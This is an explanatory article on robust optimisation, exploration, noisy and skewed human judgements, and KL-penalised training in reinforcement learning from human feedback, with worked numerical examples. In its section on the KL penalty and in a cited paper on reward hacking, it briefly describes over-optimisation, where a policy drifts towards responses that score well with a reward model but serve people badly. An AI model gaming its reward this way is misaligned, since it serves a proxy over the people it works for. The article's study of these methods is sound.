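# Robust optimisation and exploration in reinforcement learning, and how they shape learning from human feedback

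## How does a machine learn from rewards, and where do human judgements come in?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make choices using a numerical score, called the reward, that measures how good each outcome was. In games and control problems, the reward comes with the task and might be given for scoring points or keeping a pole upright. Nobody can write a formula that measures how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is. Developers of language models therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions become the reward.

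A predicted judgement can be wrong, and two older theories deal with decisions based on uncertain numbers. Robust optimisation, which comes from operations research, looks for choices that stay acceptable over the whole range of values those numbers might take. The theory of exploration treats some choices as experiments, worth making for the information they provide. The two often conflict, because robust optimisation avoids the poorly understood options that exploration favours.

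### Actions, rewards and policies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature, and it may involve chance ("at 65 degrees, switch on with probability 0.9"). At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it shifts towards the actions that earned reward, and it ends up turning the heater on when the room is cold.

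Most outcomes depend partly on chance, so the learner tries to maximise expected reward, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. Their expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. A policy that takes the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

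The thermostat makes a sequence of choices, and heating now affects the temperature later, so it has to maximise a sum of rewards over time. This sum usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts 0.73 times as much as an immediate one. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to good rewards later. When a reward arrives late, it is hard to tell which earlier actions produced it.

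A one-off choice has neither complication. When a learner repeatedly faces the same kind of one-off choice, and no choice affects later situations, it has a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The learner needs to find out only the average reward of each option.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

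Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe their training set-up as a bandit, in which the model responds to a prompt, receives one reward, and the episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives a finer-grained description, in which each token is an action and the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The next situation is always the current one with the chosen token added, and the reward is typically zero until the response ends. Since training normally doesn't discount later rewards, both descriptions give a response the same total reward. The bandit view is simpler and suffices for most of the theory of RLHF, but it is inadequate for long conversations, where one reply affects the user's next message.

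Human judgement is only one possible source of the reward. Yang and colleagues distinguish reward models fitted to labelled comparisons, rules that check an answer automatically (for example, by running code against its tests), and language models that act as judges. By Lambert's account, most of the innovation now happens in rule-checked rewards, and RLHF has become one stage in a longer process of refinement after the initial training. Its remaining role is to improve qualities that no rule can check, such as tone, helpfulness and the many small preferences people recognise but cannot spell out.

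### The three steps of RLHF

The standard method is the one Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgements.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, the point from which the later training departs.
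2. **Reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the data grew quickly. A model with 6 billion parameters then learned to give each response a single number, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their numbers.
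3. **Policy training.** The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person judged anything at this stage.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version's output to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The reward model had been trained on the same contractors' preferences, which would be a serious weakness if Ouyang and colleagues had not also recruited raters who supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

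Using the reward model in place of people saves human labour in the third step but also makes that step fragile. People have judged only some responses to some prompts. As training changes the policy, it produces responses unlike those the contractors ranked, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and fit the reward model again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from models that had been through only the first step.

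### The KL penalty

A policy that trains too long against a reward model drifts towards responses that score well and serve people badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual restraint is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability the trained policy gives to response y and π₀(y) for the probability the reference policy gives it. Then

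KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) × ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one short and one long. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the long one 0.9 and the short one 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If training had changed nothing, both logarithms would be ln 1 = 0, so the divergence would be zero.

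KL divergence depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Moving from 50/50 to 99/1 gives a divergence of 0.64, while moving from 99/1 to 50/50 gives 1.61. The second figure is larger because the new policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never gave.

RLHF then trains the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

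expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The developer chooses the number β, which sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. Suppose in the two-response case that the long response has reward 1, the short one has reward 0, and β is 0.5. A policy that stays at 50/50 scores 0.5. One that always gives the long response gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × 0.693, which leaves 0.653. The 90/10 policy scores higher than both, at 0.9 − 0.184 = 0.716. The exact optimum is to give the long response 88% of the time. With β = 2 the optimum falls to 62%, and with β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%.

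Lambert derives the general formula from which these optima follow. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. A response the reference policy would never give therefore stays at probability zero, however high its reward. Errors in the reward also change the odds between responses exponentially. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 and β is 0.5, that response's odds against any correctly rated response rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

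Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training software samples responses from the current policy and estimates the sum by averaging ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) over the sample. Ouyang and colleagues deducted the penalty token by token. They also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the training, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved. A move of a given size incurs the same penalty whether the reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons of similar behaviour or on none. To treat these two cases differently, a learner needs some measure of its uncertainty about the reward.

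### Noise and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, remains however much we study, as when we try to predict how a fair coin will land. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, can be reduced by learning more. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but could find out from a dictionary. A probability alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. A weather forecaster may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on hardly any data.

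Human judgements involve both noise and ignorance. Suppose 60% of all users would prefer one reply to another. Even a developer who knew that figure exactly could not be sure which reply the next user would choose, because individual choices are noisy. If the developer has asked only ten people, they are also ignorant of the exact figure. Asking more people reduces this ignorance, though slowly (four times as many answers halve the margin of error), but it does not reduce the noise.

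Some of the noise comes from mistakes, and some from people wanting different things. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, reserve "noise" for inattention, error and unclear guidelines. They call disagreement that reflects people's own beliefs and experience "signal", and argue for keeping it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, though they had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of the disagreements they examined to causes such as prompts that left the task open and differing tastes in response style, rather than to carelessness.

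That finding also shows that the line between noise and reducible uncertainty is not sharp. If two raters disagree because the prompt never said how long the answer should be, more verdicts on the same prompt will not help, but a clearer prompt will. Noise is the uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that uncertainty that looks irreducible may disappear once the learner can observe something further about each case.

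A worse possibility is that the judgements are skewed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often give answers without holding a real opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The average therefore depends heavily on whose answers go into it, although this does not prove that the remaining annotators were right. Collecting more answers from the same pool would make a skewed average look more precise without correcting the skew.

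An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number, without indicating how much evidence supports it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures two kinds of uncertainty separately. It measures uncertainty from lack of evidence by how much the outputs of several separately trained models (an ensemble) differ for an action, and disagreement among people by how much several annotators' scores vary. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the first kind, using lower and upper bounds on each reward that are equally far from the estimate. In earlier work, some researchers used such estimates to lower the scores of uncertain responses so that the policy would avoid them, while others used them to choose uncertain responses for people to judge, because those judgements would be the most informative.

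### Three styles of reply

Both uses appear in a case small enough to work by hand. A chatbot can reply in one of three styles, A, B or C. Each user sees one reply and says whether they liked it, which counts as a reward of 1 or 0, so the expected reward of a style is the share of all users who would like it. So far the developer has these results:

| Style | Liked | Shown | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
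|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.91 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.17 to 1 |

The intervals come from the normal approximation, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of users. For A that is 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.24/80), or 0.60 ± 0.11. The approximation is crude for C, which has only five verdicts, and its upper end of 1.03 has to be cut to 1. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate for small samples, gives 0.23 to 0.88 for C, 0.42 to 0.85 for B and 0.49 to 0.70 for A. A still has the highest lower end and C the highest upper end.

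The intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If the developer showed style A to 8,000 users and 60% liked it, the interval would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61, but four in ten users would still dislike the reply. The intervals also do not account for skew in the sample, for instance if people who rate replies differ from those who do not.

A developer who takes the estimates as exact will make the nominal choice and pick style B, which has the best estimate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also uses "nominal" for ordinary RLHF, which maximises the learned reward as though it were the average preference of the user population. A developer who wants robustness, meaning the best result that still holds if the estimates are too high, will compare the lower ends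 of the intervals and pick A, at 0.49 against 0.43 and 0.17 for the others. Exploration means trying C, which has the highest upper end and could turn out to be the best style by a wide margin.

A and C have the same estimate, 0.60, so the robust choice differs from the exploratory one only because the amount of evidence differs. We can also learn more from another trial of the option with less evidence. If the share of likes held steady, twenty more verdicts on C would cut its margin of error from 0.43 to 0.19, while twenty more on A would cut A's only from 0.107 to 0.096.

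## What is robust optimisation, and what does its protection cost?

Robust optimisation starts from an uncertainty set, the collection of values that the unknown numbers may take. It rates each choice by the worst result that any value in the set would produce, and takes the choice with the best rating. A developer who chooses reply style A because its interval has the highest lower end is doing this on a small scale.

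In symbols, let x be the choice, u the unknown numbers and f(x, u) the result. The nominal choice maximises f(x, û), where û stands for the estimates. The robust counterpart of that problem is

maximise, over the choices x, the minimum of f(x, u) over all u in U,

where U is the uncertainty set. For the chatbot, u consists of the true shares of users who would like A, B and C, and U can contain every combination in which each share lies within its 95% interval. The inner minimum for each style is then the lower end of its interval, so the robust choice is A, with a guarantee of 0.49. That guarantee is only as good as the set, and it lapses if A's true share lies below the interval.

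Most practical problems also have constraints, such as a budget or a load that a bridge must bear. A robust plan has to satisfy every constraint for every member of the set. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) explain that this approach assumes the planner fixes the decision before learning the true numbers, is responsible for the consequences only if those numbers lie in the set, and cannot tolerate any violation when they do.

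Their introductory example is a drug company that can extract an active ingredient from either of two raw materials. At the nominal ingredient contents, material II supplies the ingredient at $9,995 per gram and material I at $10,000, so the company would buy only material II and expect a profit of about $8,820. But the ingredient content of material II may be off by 2%, and that of material I by only 0.5%. If material II falls 2% short, the company makes 2% less of the drug from material it has already paid for, and its profit drops by more than a fifth. Under the robust plan, the company buys only material I and is guaranteed a profit of about $8,295. It gives up 6% of the nominal profit to avoid a much larger loss. The chatbot developer similarly accepts A's slightly lower estimate because it is less uncertain than B's.

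### From Wald's rule to a working method

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, between 1939 and 1950. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, applied the idea to linear programs, in which the quantity to optimise and the constraints are weighted sums of the decision variables. Soyster replaced fixed numbers in these programs with sets of values, and accepted only plans that satisfy the constraints for every value in those sets.

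Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject from the following two decades. Several groups revived the idea independently around 1997, including Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), who stated the robust counterpart for a broad class of problems.

Robust optimisation was difficult partly because an uncertainty set usually has infinitely many members, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, and no computer can check them one by one. For many sets, though, a short formula gives the worst member. Suppose a constraint contains the term 5x, and the 5 may be anything from 4.9 to 5.1. The largest possible value of the term is 5x + 0.1|x|, so one constraint using this value replaces all the others. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that robust linear programs reduce to finite, efficiently solvable problems for a wide range of sets.

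### Small errors, large failures

The case for robust optimisation rests largely on two demonstrations. The first, in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), is the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer gives each ring a weight, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response should lie between 0.9 and 1 in a narrow band of directions and be as small as possible in most others. The nominal design reduces the largest unwanted response, called the sidelobe level, to 0.018, about 2% of the wanted signal.

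Real hardware cannot reproduce the weights exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas, giving each weight a random error of at most 0.1%. The stray response, or sidelobe level, was 97 to 536 times as strong as the signal the antenna was supposed to pick up.

If errors of one part in a thousand add up to 536, the magnitudes of the terms in the weighted sum must total at least 536,000. The nominal design therefore reached 0.018 by making huge positive and negative terms cancel almost perfectly, which solves the problem as written but is useless in practice.

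The robust design has a sidelobe level of 0.065 without errors, and between 0.0653 and 0.0657 with the same 0.1% errors. Even with 2% errors, twenty times those it was designed for, the level never exceeded 0.072, though the design missed the required band by up to 0.009. Without errors, the robust design's sidelobe level is more than three times the nominal design's, but nobody could build an antenna that attains the nominal level.

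Because an antenna might be an unusually delicate case, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library for testing optimisation software. Many of these come from real applications. A coefficient such as 8.598819 is probably a measurement or a forecast, so they treated such numbers as uncertain and simple ones, such as 1, as exact. They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the usual solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's limit, and in six of those by more than 100%.

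Linear programs are prone to this because their best solutions lie on the boundary of what the constraints permit. A solution with slack in every constraint could still be improved. An error in a binding constraint therefore has a roughly even chance of making the solution violate it. In a problem called PILOT4, random errors of up to 0.1% in one constraint caused a violation half the time, and Ben-Tal and colleagues put the average violation at 125%.

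Making solutions robust to 0.1% errors never worsened the objective by more than 1% in any of these problems. The study depends on a guess, based on how the coefficients look, about which ones are uncertain. In 77 of the 90 problems, the usual solution did not fail in this drastic way. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) therefore advises solving the nominal problem first, testing how its solution copes with errors, and stopping there if it copes well enough.

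### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

How much performance a robust solution gives up for protection depends largely on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose a lorry carries 100 crates, and each may weigh up to 1 kg more or less than its label. The loader has to decide how much capacity to leave free.

In a box set, each number ranges over its own interval regardless of the others. All 100 crates may then be 1 kg overweight at once, so the loader must leave 100 kg free. This is the safest choice but usually wasteful, because independent errors hardly ever all reach their worst values at once.

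An ellipsoidal set is rounded, so it leaves out the corners of the box, where every number takes its worst value at once. The planner chooses a safety level Ω, and the reserve becomes Ω times the square root of the sum of the squared errors. With Ω = 3, the loader leaves 3 × √100 = 30 kg free. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the chance of overloading is at most exp(−Ω²/2), which is 1.1%.

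In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budgeted set, in which at most Γ unknowns may take their worst values. A loader who sets Γ at 30 leaves room for the 30 largest possible crate errors, which is again 30 kg. Gorissen and colleagues give exp(−Γ²/(2n)) as a simple bound on the chance of failure with n unknowns, which is also 1.1% here.

The two reserves are equal only because every crate's weight could be off by the same amount. If half the crates could be off by 1.5 kg and half by 0.5 kg, the budgeted set would require 45 kg and the ellipsoid about 34 kg for the same bound. Planners often accept the larger reserve because a budgeted set keeps a linear program linear, whereas an ellipsoid adds square roots that make it harder to solve.

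The shape of the uncertainty set also mattered in the antenna study. Both designs withstood 0.1% errors, but the one Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built with a box set had a sidelobe level of 0.110, compared with 0.065 for the ellipsoidal design.

With three reply styles, the shape of the set can change the decision. A policy may mix styles, showing A to some users and B or C to others. The margins of error are 0.107 for A, 0.239 for B and 0.429 for C, and each set limits the styles' shortfalls as fractions of these margins. The box lets all three fractions reach 1 together, the ellipsoid limits the sum of their squares to 1, and a budget of one limits the sum of the fractions to 1.

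| Uncertainty set | Best mixture of A, B and C | Guaranteed share of likes |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.49 |
| Ellipsoid | 70%, 26%, 4% | 0.52 |
| Budget of one | 59%, 26%, 15% | 0.55 |

Mixing styles doesn't help against a box, because every style can fall to its lower end at once and A's lower end is the highest. Under the budget, if one style falls all the way to its lower end, the others can't fall at all, so spreading users across styles limits how far the average can drop. The 59/26/15 mixture has an estimated average of 0.618. It gives the less certain styles fewer users, so the average drops by 0.063 whichever style falls to its lower end.

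The higher guarantees depend on the errors not all going in the same direction. If one faulty scale weighed all the crates, they could all be overweight. Likewise, if the people who rated the replies are easier to please than users in general, all three estimates are too high. In the worst corner of the box, the 59/26/15 mixture earns 0.43, while A alone still earns 0.49. A planner who suspects a common cause of error therefore has good reason to keep the box or to describe that cause explicitly in the uncertainty set.

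### The price of protection

Worst-case planning can be criticised for sacrificing good results to guard against coincidences that will never happen. Bertsimas and Sim measured this sacrifice on a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses the most valuable collection of items that stays under a weight limit. There were 200 items, and each weight could differ from its stated value by up to 10%. The best collection was worth 5,592 if the stated weights were exact. Full protection, which assumes every item is as heavy as possible, reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%.

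Partial protection gave up much less value. Allowing for about 37 of the 200 weights to take their worst values reduced the total value by 1.54% and kept the chance of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57%. The simple formula above gives a bound of about 3%, but Bertsimas and Sim derived a tighter one. Eliminating that remaining risk would reduce the value by another four percentage points.

The amount of performance that robust solutions give up varies widely from one problem to another. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a truss, a framework of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A stray load only 1% as large bent this truss 17 times as much as the intended load did. A robust version was only 0.2% less stiff under the intended load and stayed almost as stiff under all the small stray loads in the uncertainty set. Robust antenna designs give up far more nominal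 performance than that, while robust solutions to the NETLIB problems give up less than 1%. These results make it hard to claim in general either that robust solutions are too cautious or that they sacrifice little performance.

A planner who knows how the errors are distributed could use the probabilities directly to look for the best plan whose chance of failure stays below some limit. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared this approach with three kinds of robust set on a portfolio of ten stock and bond indices, using 300 months of returns. When future returns followed the historical distribution exactly, the probabilistic method did better, as expected, but it lowered the chance of losing money by at most around 2–3%. When they altered each return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods beat the probabilistic one at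 every level of return they tried. They used one random set of alterations, which they describe as typical.

The budgeted set was the most cautious of the three when the history was exactly right, and the alterations hardly affected it. The robust problems were also far quicker to solve: 600 of them took less than ten minutes, against more than five hours for eight of the probabilistic ones. Probabilities are themselves estimates, and a plan tuned closely to them can be as brittle as the nominal antenna. (When a planner wants protection against errors in the probabilities, the uncertainty set consists of distributions, and is then an ambiguity set.)

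It is also unclear how much a small probability of failure should reassure someone who faces the risk only once. Ben-Tal and colleagues contrast a regular lottery player, who plays hundreds of times and can expect the results to roughly match the odds, with a member of a pension fund, who has only one pension to retire on. They accept that probabilities make sense for a service like a call centre, where a 1% failure rate means that one caller in a hundred is unhappy. The chatbot involves both kinds of risk. Individual likes and dislikes average out over thousands of users, but an error in the estimated share does not, because the developer picks one style for every user.

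Two refinements reduce caution without weakening the guarantee. Maximin ranks options with the same worst case equally, even if one is better everywhere else. Suppose two plans both yield 0.5 at worst, but one yields 0.6 at best and the other 0.9. A solver may return the first. Gorissen and colleagues recommend a remedy from Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis, which is to solve the robust problem and then solve it again for the expected conditions while holding the worst case at the level already secured.

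The planner may also be able to postpone part of the decision. A factory must set this month's output now, but it can set next month's after seeing this month's sales. In a small example with two unknown numbers, Gorissen and colleagues let the planner see one of them before settling part of the plan, which raised the guaranteed value from 29 to 31. Seeing the other number instead brought no improvement. Information can therefore make a worst-case planner less cautious, but only if it is relevant to the decision.

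### How large should the set be?

This still leaves open how large to make the set, which can determine the robust choice. In the chatbot example, A's estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.055, and B's is 0.67 with a standard error of 0.122. Subtracting one standard error, which corresponds to a 68% interval, puts the lower end for both at about 0.545. With narrower intervals the robust choice is B, and with wider ones it is A. If the set allows any share from 0 to 1, every style has a guarantee of zero, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one to another.

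The mathematics doesn't make 95% the right level. Ben-Tal and colleagues mainly leave the choice of set to whoever knows the application, unless a trustworthy probability model already exists. If one does, the planner can work backwards from an acceptable chance of failure to a set.

Even then it is easy to build a set that is much too large. Gorissen and colleagues warn that a 95% guarantee does not require the set to contain the true numbers with 95% probability. A constraint can also hold for many values outside the set, since some errors only make it easier to satisfy. With ten independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, a sphere around the estimates needs a radius of 4.28 to contain the true numbers 95% of the time. For a single linear constraint to hold 95% of the time, a radius of 1.64 is enough. With the larger sphere, the constraint fails only about once in 100,000 cases,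 and the planner gives up performance for more protection than they wanted.

The same gap appears on a smaller scale in the chatbot example. If the three intervals were exact and independent, all three would contain the true shares with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. But the developer who picks A only needs A's true share to be no lower than the bottom of its interval, which has a probability of about 97.5%.

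Robust optimisation also guarantees nothing about errors outside the set, so a plan may be safe for every error up to 15% and disastrous at 15.1%. A planner can add a margin by enlarging the set, much as engineers make a bar perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times as thick as the calculation requires. Ben-Tal and colleagues propose a less strict alternative, which requires the constraints to hold fully inside the set and limits how quickly violations can grow outside it. Neither method helps much if the set is centred in the wrong place, as it may be when the raters are unlike other users.

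### Regret instead of the worst case

Another response to over-caution is to change what the planner compares. Suppose option one always gives a reward of 0.50, while option two gives either 0.45 or 0.95, and nobody knows which. A maximin planner compares the worst cases, 0.50 and 0.45, and takes option one. It gives up a possible gain of 0.45 to avoid a possible loss of 0.05.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging an option by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

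| | If option two pays 0.45 | If option two pays 0.95 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of option one | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Regret of option two | 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.05 |

By this rule, the planner takes option two. A planner who can randomise does slightly better by taking option two with probability 0.9. The expected regret is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 in the bad case and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 in the good case.

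Minimax regret does not always favour the uncertain option. If each reply style's share can lie anywhere in its 95% interval, the largest regret from choosing A is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, which occurs when A turns out at 0.49 and C at 1. The largest regret is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 for B and 0.91 − 0.17 = 0.74 for C. If the developer must pick a single style, minimax regret therefore agrees with maximin on A. C could beat A by as much as 0.51, but it could also trail A by as much as 0.74. The developer still has to choose an uncertainty set under minimax regret, since these figures all come from the ends of the intervals.

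An awkward property of minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on a third that the planner rejects. For example, a third option might pay 1 when option two pays 0.45, and nothing when option two pays 0.95. In the first case, the regrets of options one and two are now 0.50 and 0.55, because the best available payoff is 1. In the second case, they are still 0.45 and 0. The largest regrets are 0.50 for option one, 0.55 for option two and 0.95 for option three, so the planner switches from option two to option one. Maximin picks option one whether or not option three is available.

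Some decision theorists consider this a serious defect, since the payoffs of options one and two have not changed. A defender can reply that regret measures missed opportunities, and that option three creates a new one. The dispute matters in practice for language models because Wang and colleagues base their RLHF method on a regret criterion, and the result of any such method depends on which alternative policies count as missed opportunities.

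## How does robustness work when the unknown is a probability or a whole environment?

A developer who tests a chatbot on today's users learns how well it serves that particular mix of people. The mix may change after release, or the test may have reached some groups more easily than others. The unknown is then a probability distribution, and the planner needs an ambiguity set of distributions that might turn out to be the true one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them:

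maximise, over policies, the minimum of the expected reward over all distributions q in the ambiguity set.

Researchers often picture the inner minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the most harmful probabilities the set allows.

Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of a chatbot's users, and the developer is choosing between two policies. The first two columns show the share of each group that a policy satisfies, and the other two show the average over all users.

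| | Majority | Minority | Average, minority at 10% | Average, minority at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy one | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Policy two | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.684 |

Policy one has the higher average at the stated shares. If the minority's share may rise to 30%, the adversary sets it to 30%, because both policies serve the minority worse than the majority, and policy two then has the higher average. With a minority share of m, the averages are 0.80 − 0.50m for policy one and 0.72 − 0.12m for policy two, which are equal at m = 0.21. The robust choice therefore switches to policy two once the ambiguity set includes minority shares above 21%.

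In ordinary robust optimisation, the adversary could pick the single worst outcome, which here is a user from the minority, so the policies would rate 0.30 and 0.60 however small that group was. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents DRO as a compromise between robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities, and stochastic programming, which assumes they are known exactly. It credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

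### What the adversary may do

Scarf's ambiguity set contained every distribution with the given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so such a set always includes some that ample data would rule out. Later work more often starts from the observed distribution p and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of it. The measure of distance determines which shifts use little of the distance allowed to the adversary and which are impossible.

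A KL set admits every q whose divergence KL(q ‖ p) is at most some radius r. This is the divergence that RLHF uses to penalise a policy, applied here to the mix of users. Moving the minority from 10% to 30% costs 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each case by a factor that grows exponentially as its reward f falls, so that q is proportional to p × exp(−f/λ). The worst expected reward is then

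the maximum, over λ > 0, of −λ ln(the sum of p × exp(−f/λ) over all cases) − λr.

The search is now over a single number, λ, instead of infinitely many distributions. For policy one and r = 0.154, the best λ is about 0.37 and the formula gives 0.65, as in the table.

A chi-squared set limits the sum of (q − p)²/p over all cases. The same shift, moving the minority from 10% to 30%, gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.04/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 = 0.444. KL and chi-squared divergence differ most in how they treat rare cases. Raising a one-in-a-thousand case to 10% gives a KL divergence of 0.37, about 2.4 times that of the minority shift. Its chi-squared divergence is 9.8, or 22 times that of the minority shift. A KL set therefore gives more protection to a planner who fears that something now very rare will become common.

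Guarding against a small chi-squared set is the same as penalising the standard deviation of rewards. Suppose rewards under p have mean f̄ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the radius of the set. Since the probabilities in q and p both add up to 1, the adversary changes the average by the sum of (q − p)(f − f̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least −√ρ × σ. The adversary reaches that limit by setting q = p × [1 − √ρ(f − f̄)/σ], which is possible as long as the set is small enough that no probability becomes negative. The worst expected reward is therefore f̄ − √ρ × σ. The standard deviation of satisfaction across users is 0.15 under policy one and 0.036 under policy two. With √ρ = 0.667, the worst cases are 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 and 0.708 − 0.024 = 0.684, the same figures as before.

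This formula also connects DRO with the confidence intervals for the three reply styles. If ρ = 1.96²/n, the worst case is f̄ − 1.96σ/√n, the lower end of the 95% interval. Using the lower end for style A therefore amounts to letting an adversary slightly reweight style A's 80 verdicts. Kuhn and colleagues report that many penalties popular in machine learning are equivalent to robustness against some ambiguity set.

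Under both measures, the adversary can only reweight cases already in the data, so a type of user who never appeared in the test keeps a probability of zero. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that sets of this kind cannot represent a change in which cases are possible.

A Wasserstein set removes that restriction by letting the adversary move the cases themselves, with a limit on the amount of probability moved times the distance. Suppose users are placed on a scale of how unusual their requests are, with the majority at 0 and the minority at 1, and satisfaction falls in a straight line between them. With a limit of 0.2, the adversary can move 20% of users from 0 to 1, or 40% of users halfway, to a kind of person nobody tested. Either move lowers policy one's average by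 0.10 and policy two's by 0.024, because on a straight line the loss equals the limit times the slope. The planner has to supply the scale, which is easier for physical measurements than for requests to a chatbot.

A single budget for the whole range can also give the adversary too much freedom. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the adversary may use the entire budget in the region that matters most to the decision, producing distributions that are very unlikely to have generated the data. They divide the range into regions and give each its own budget.

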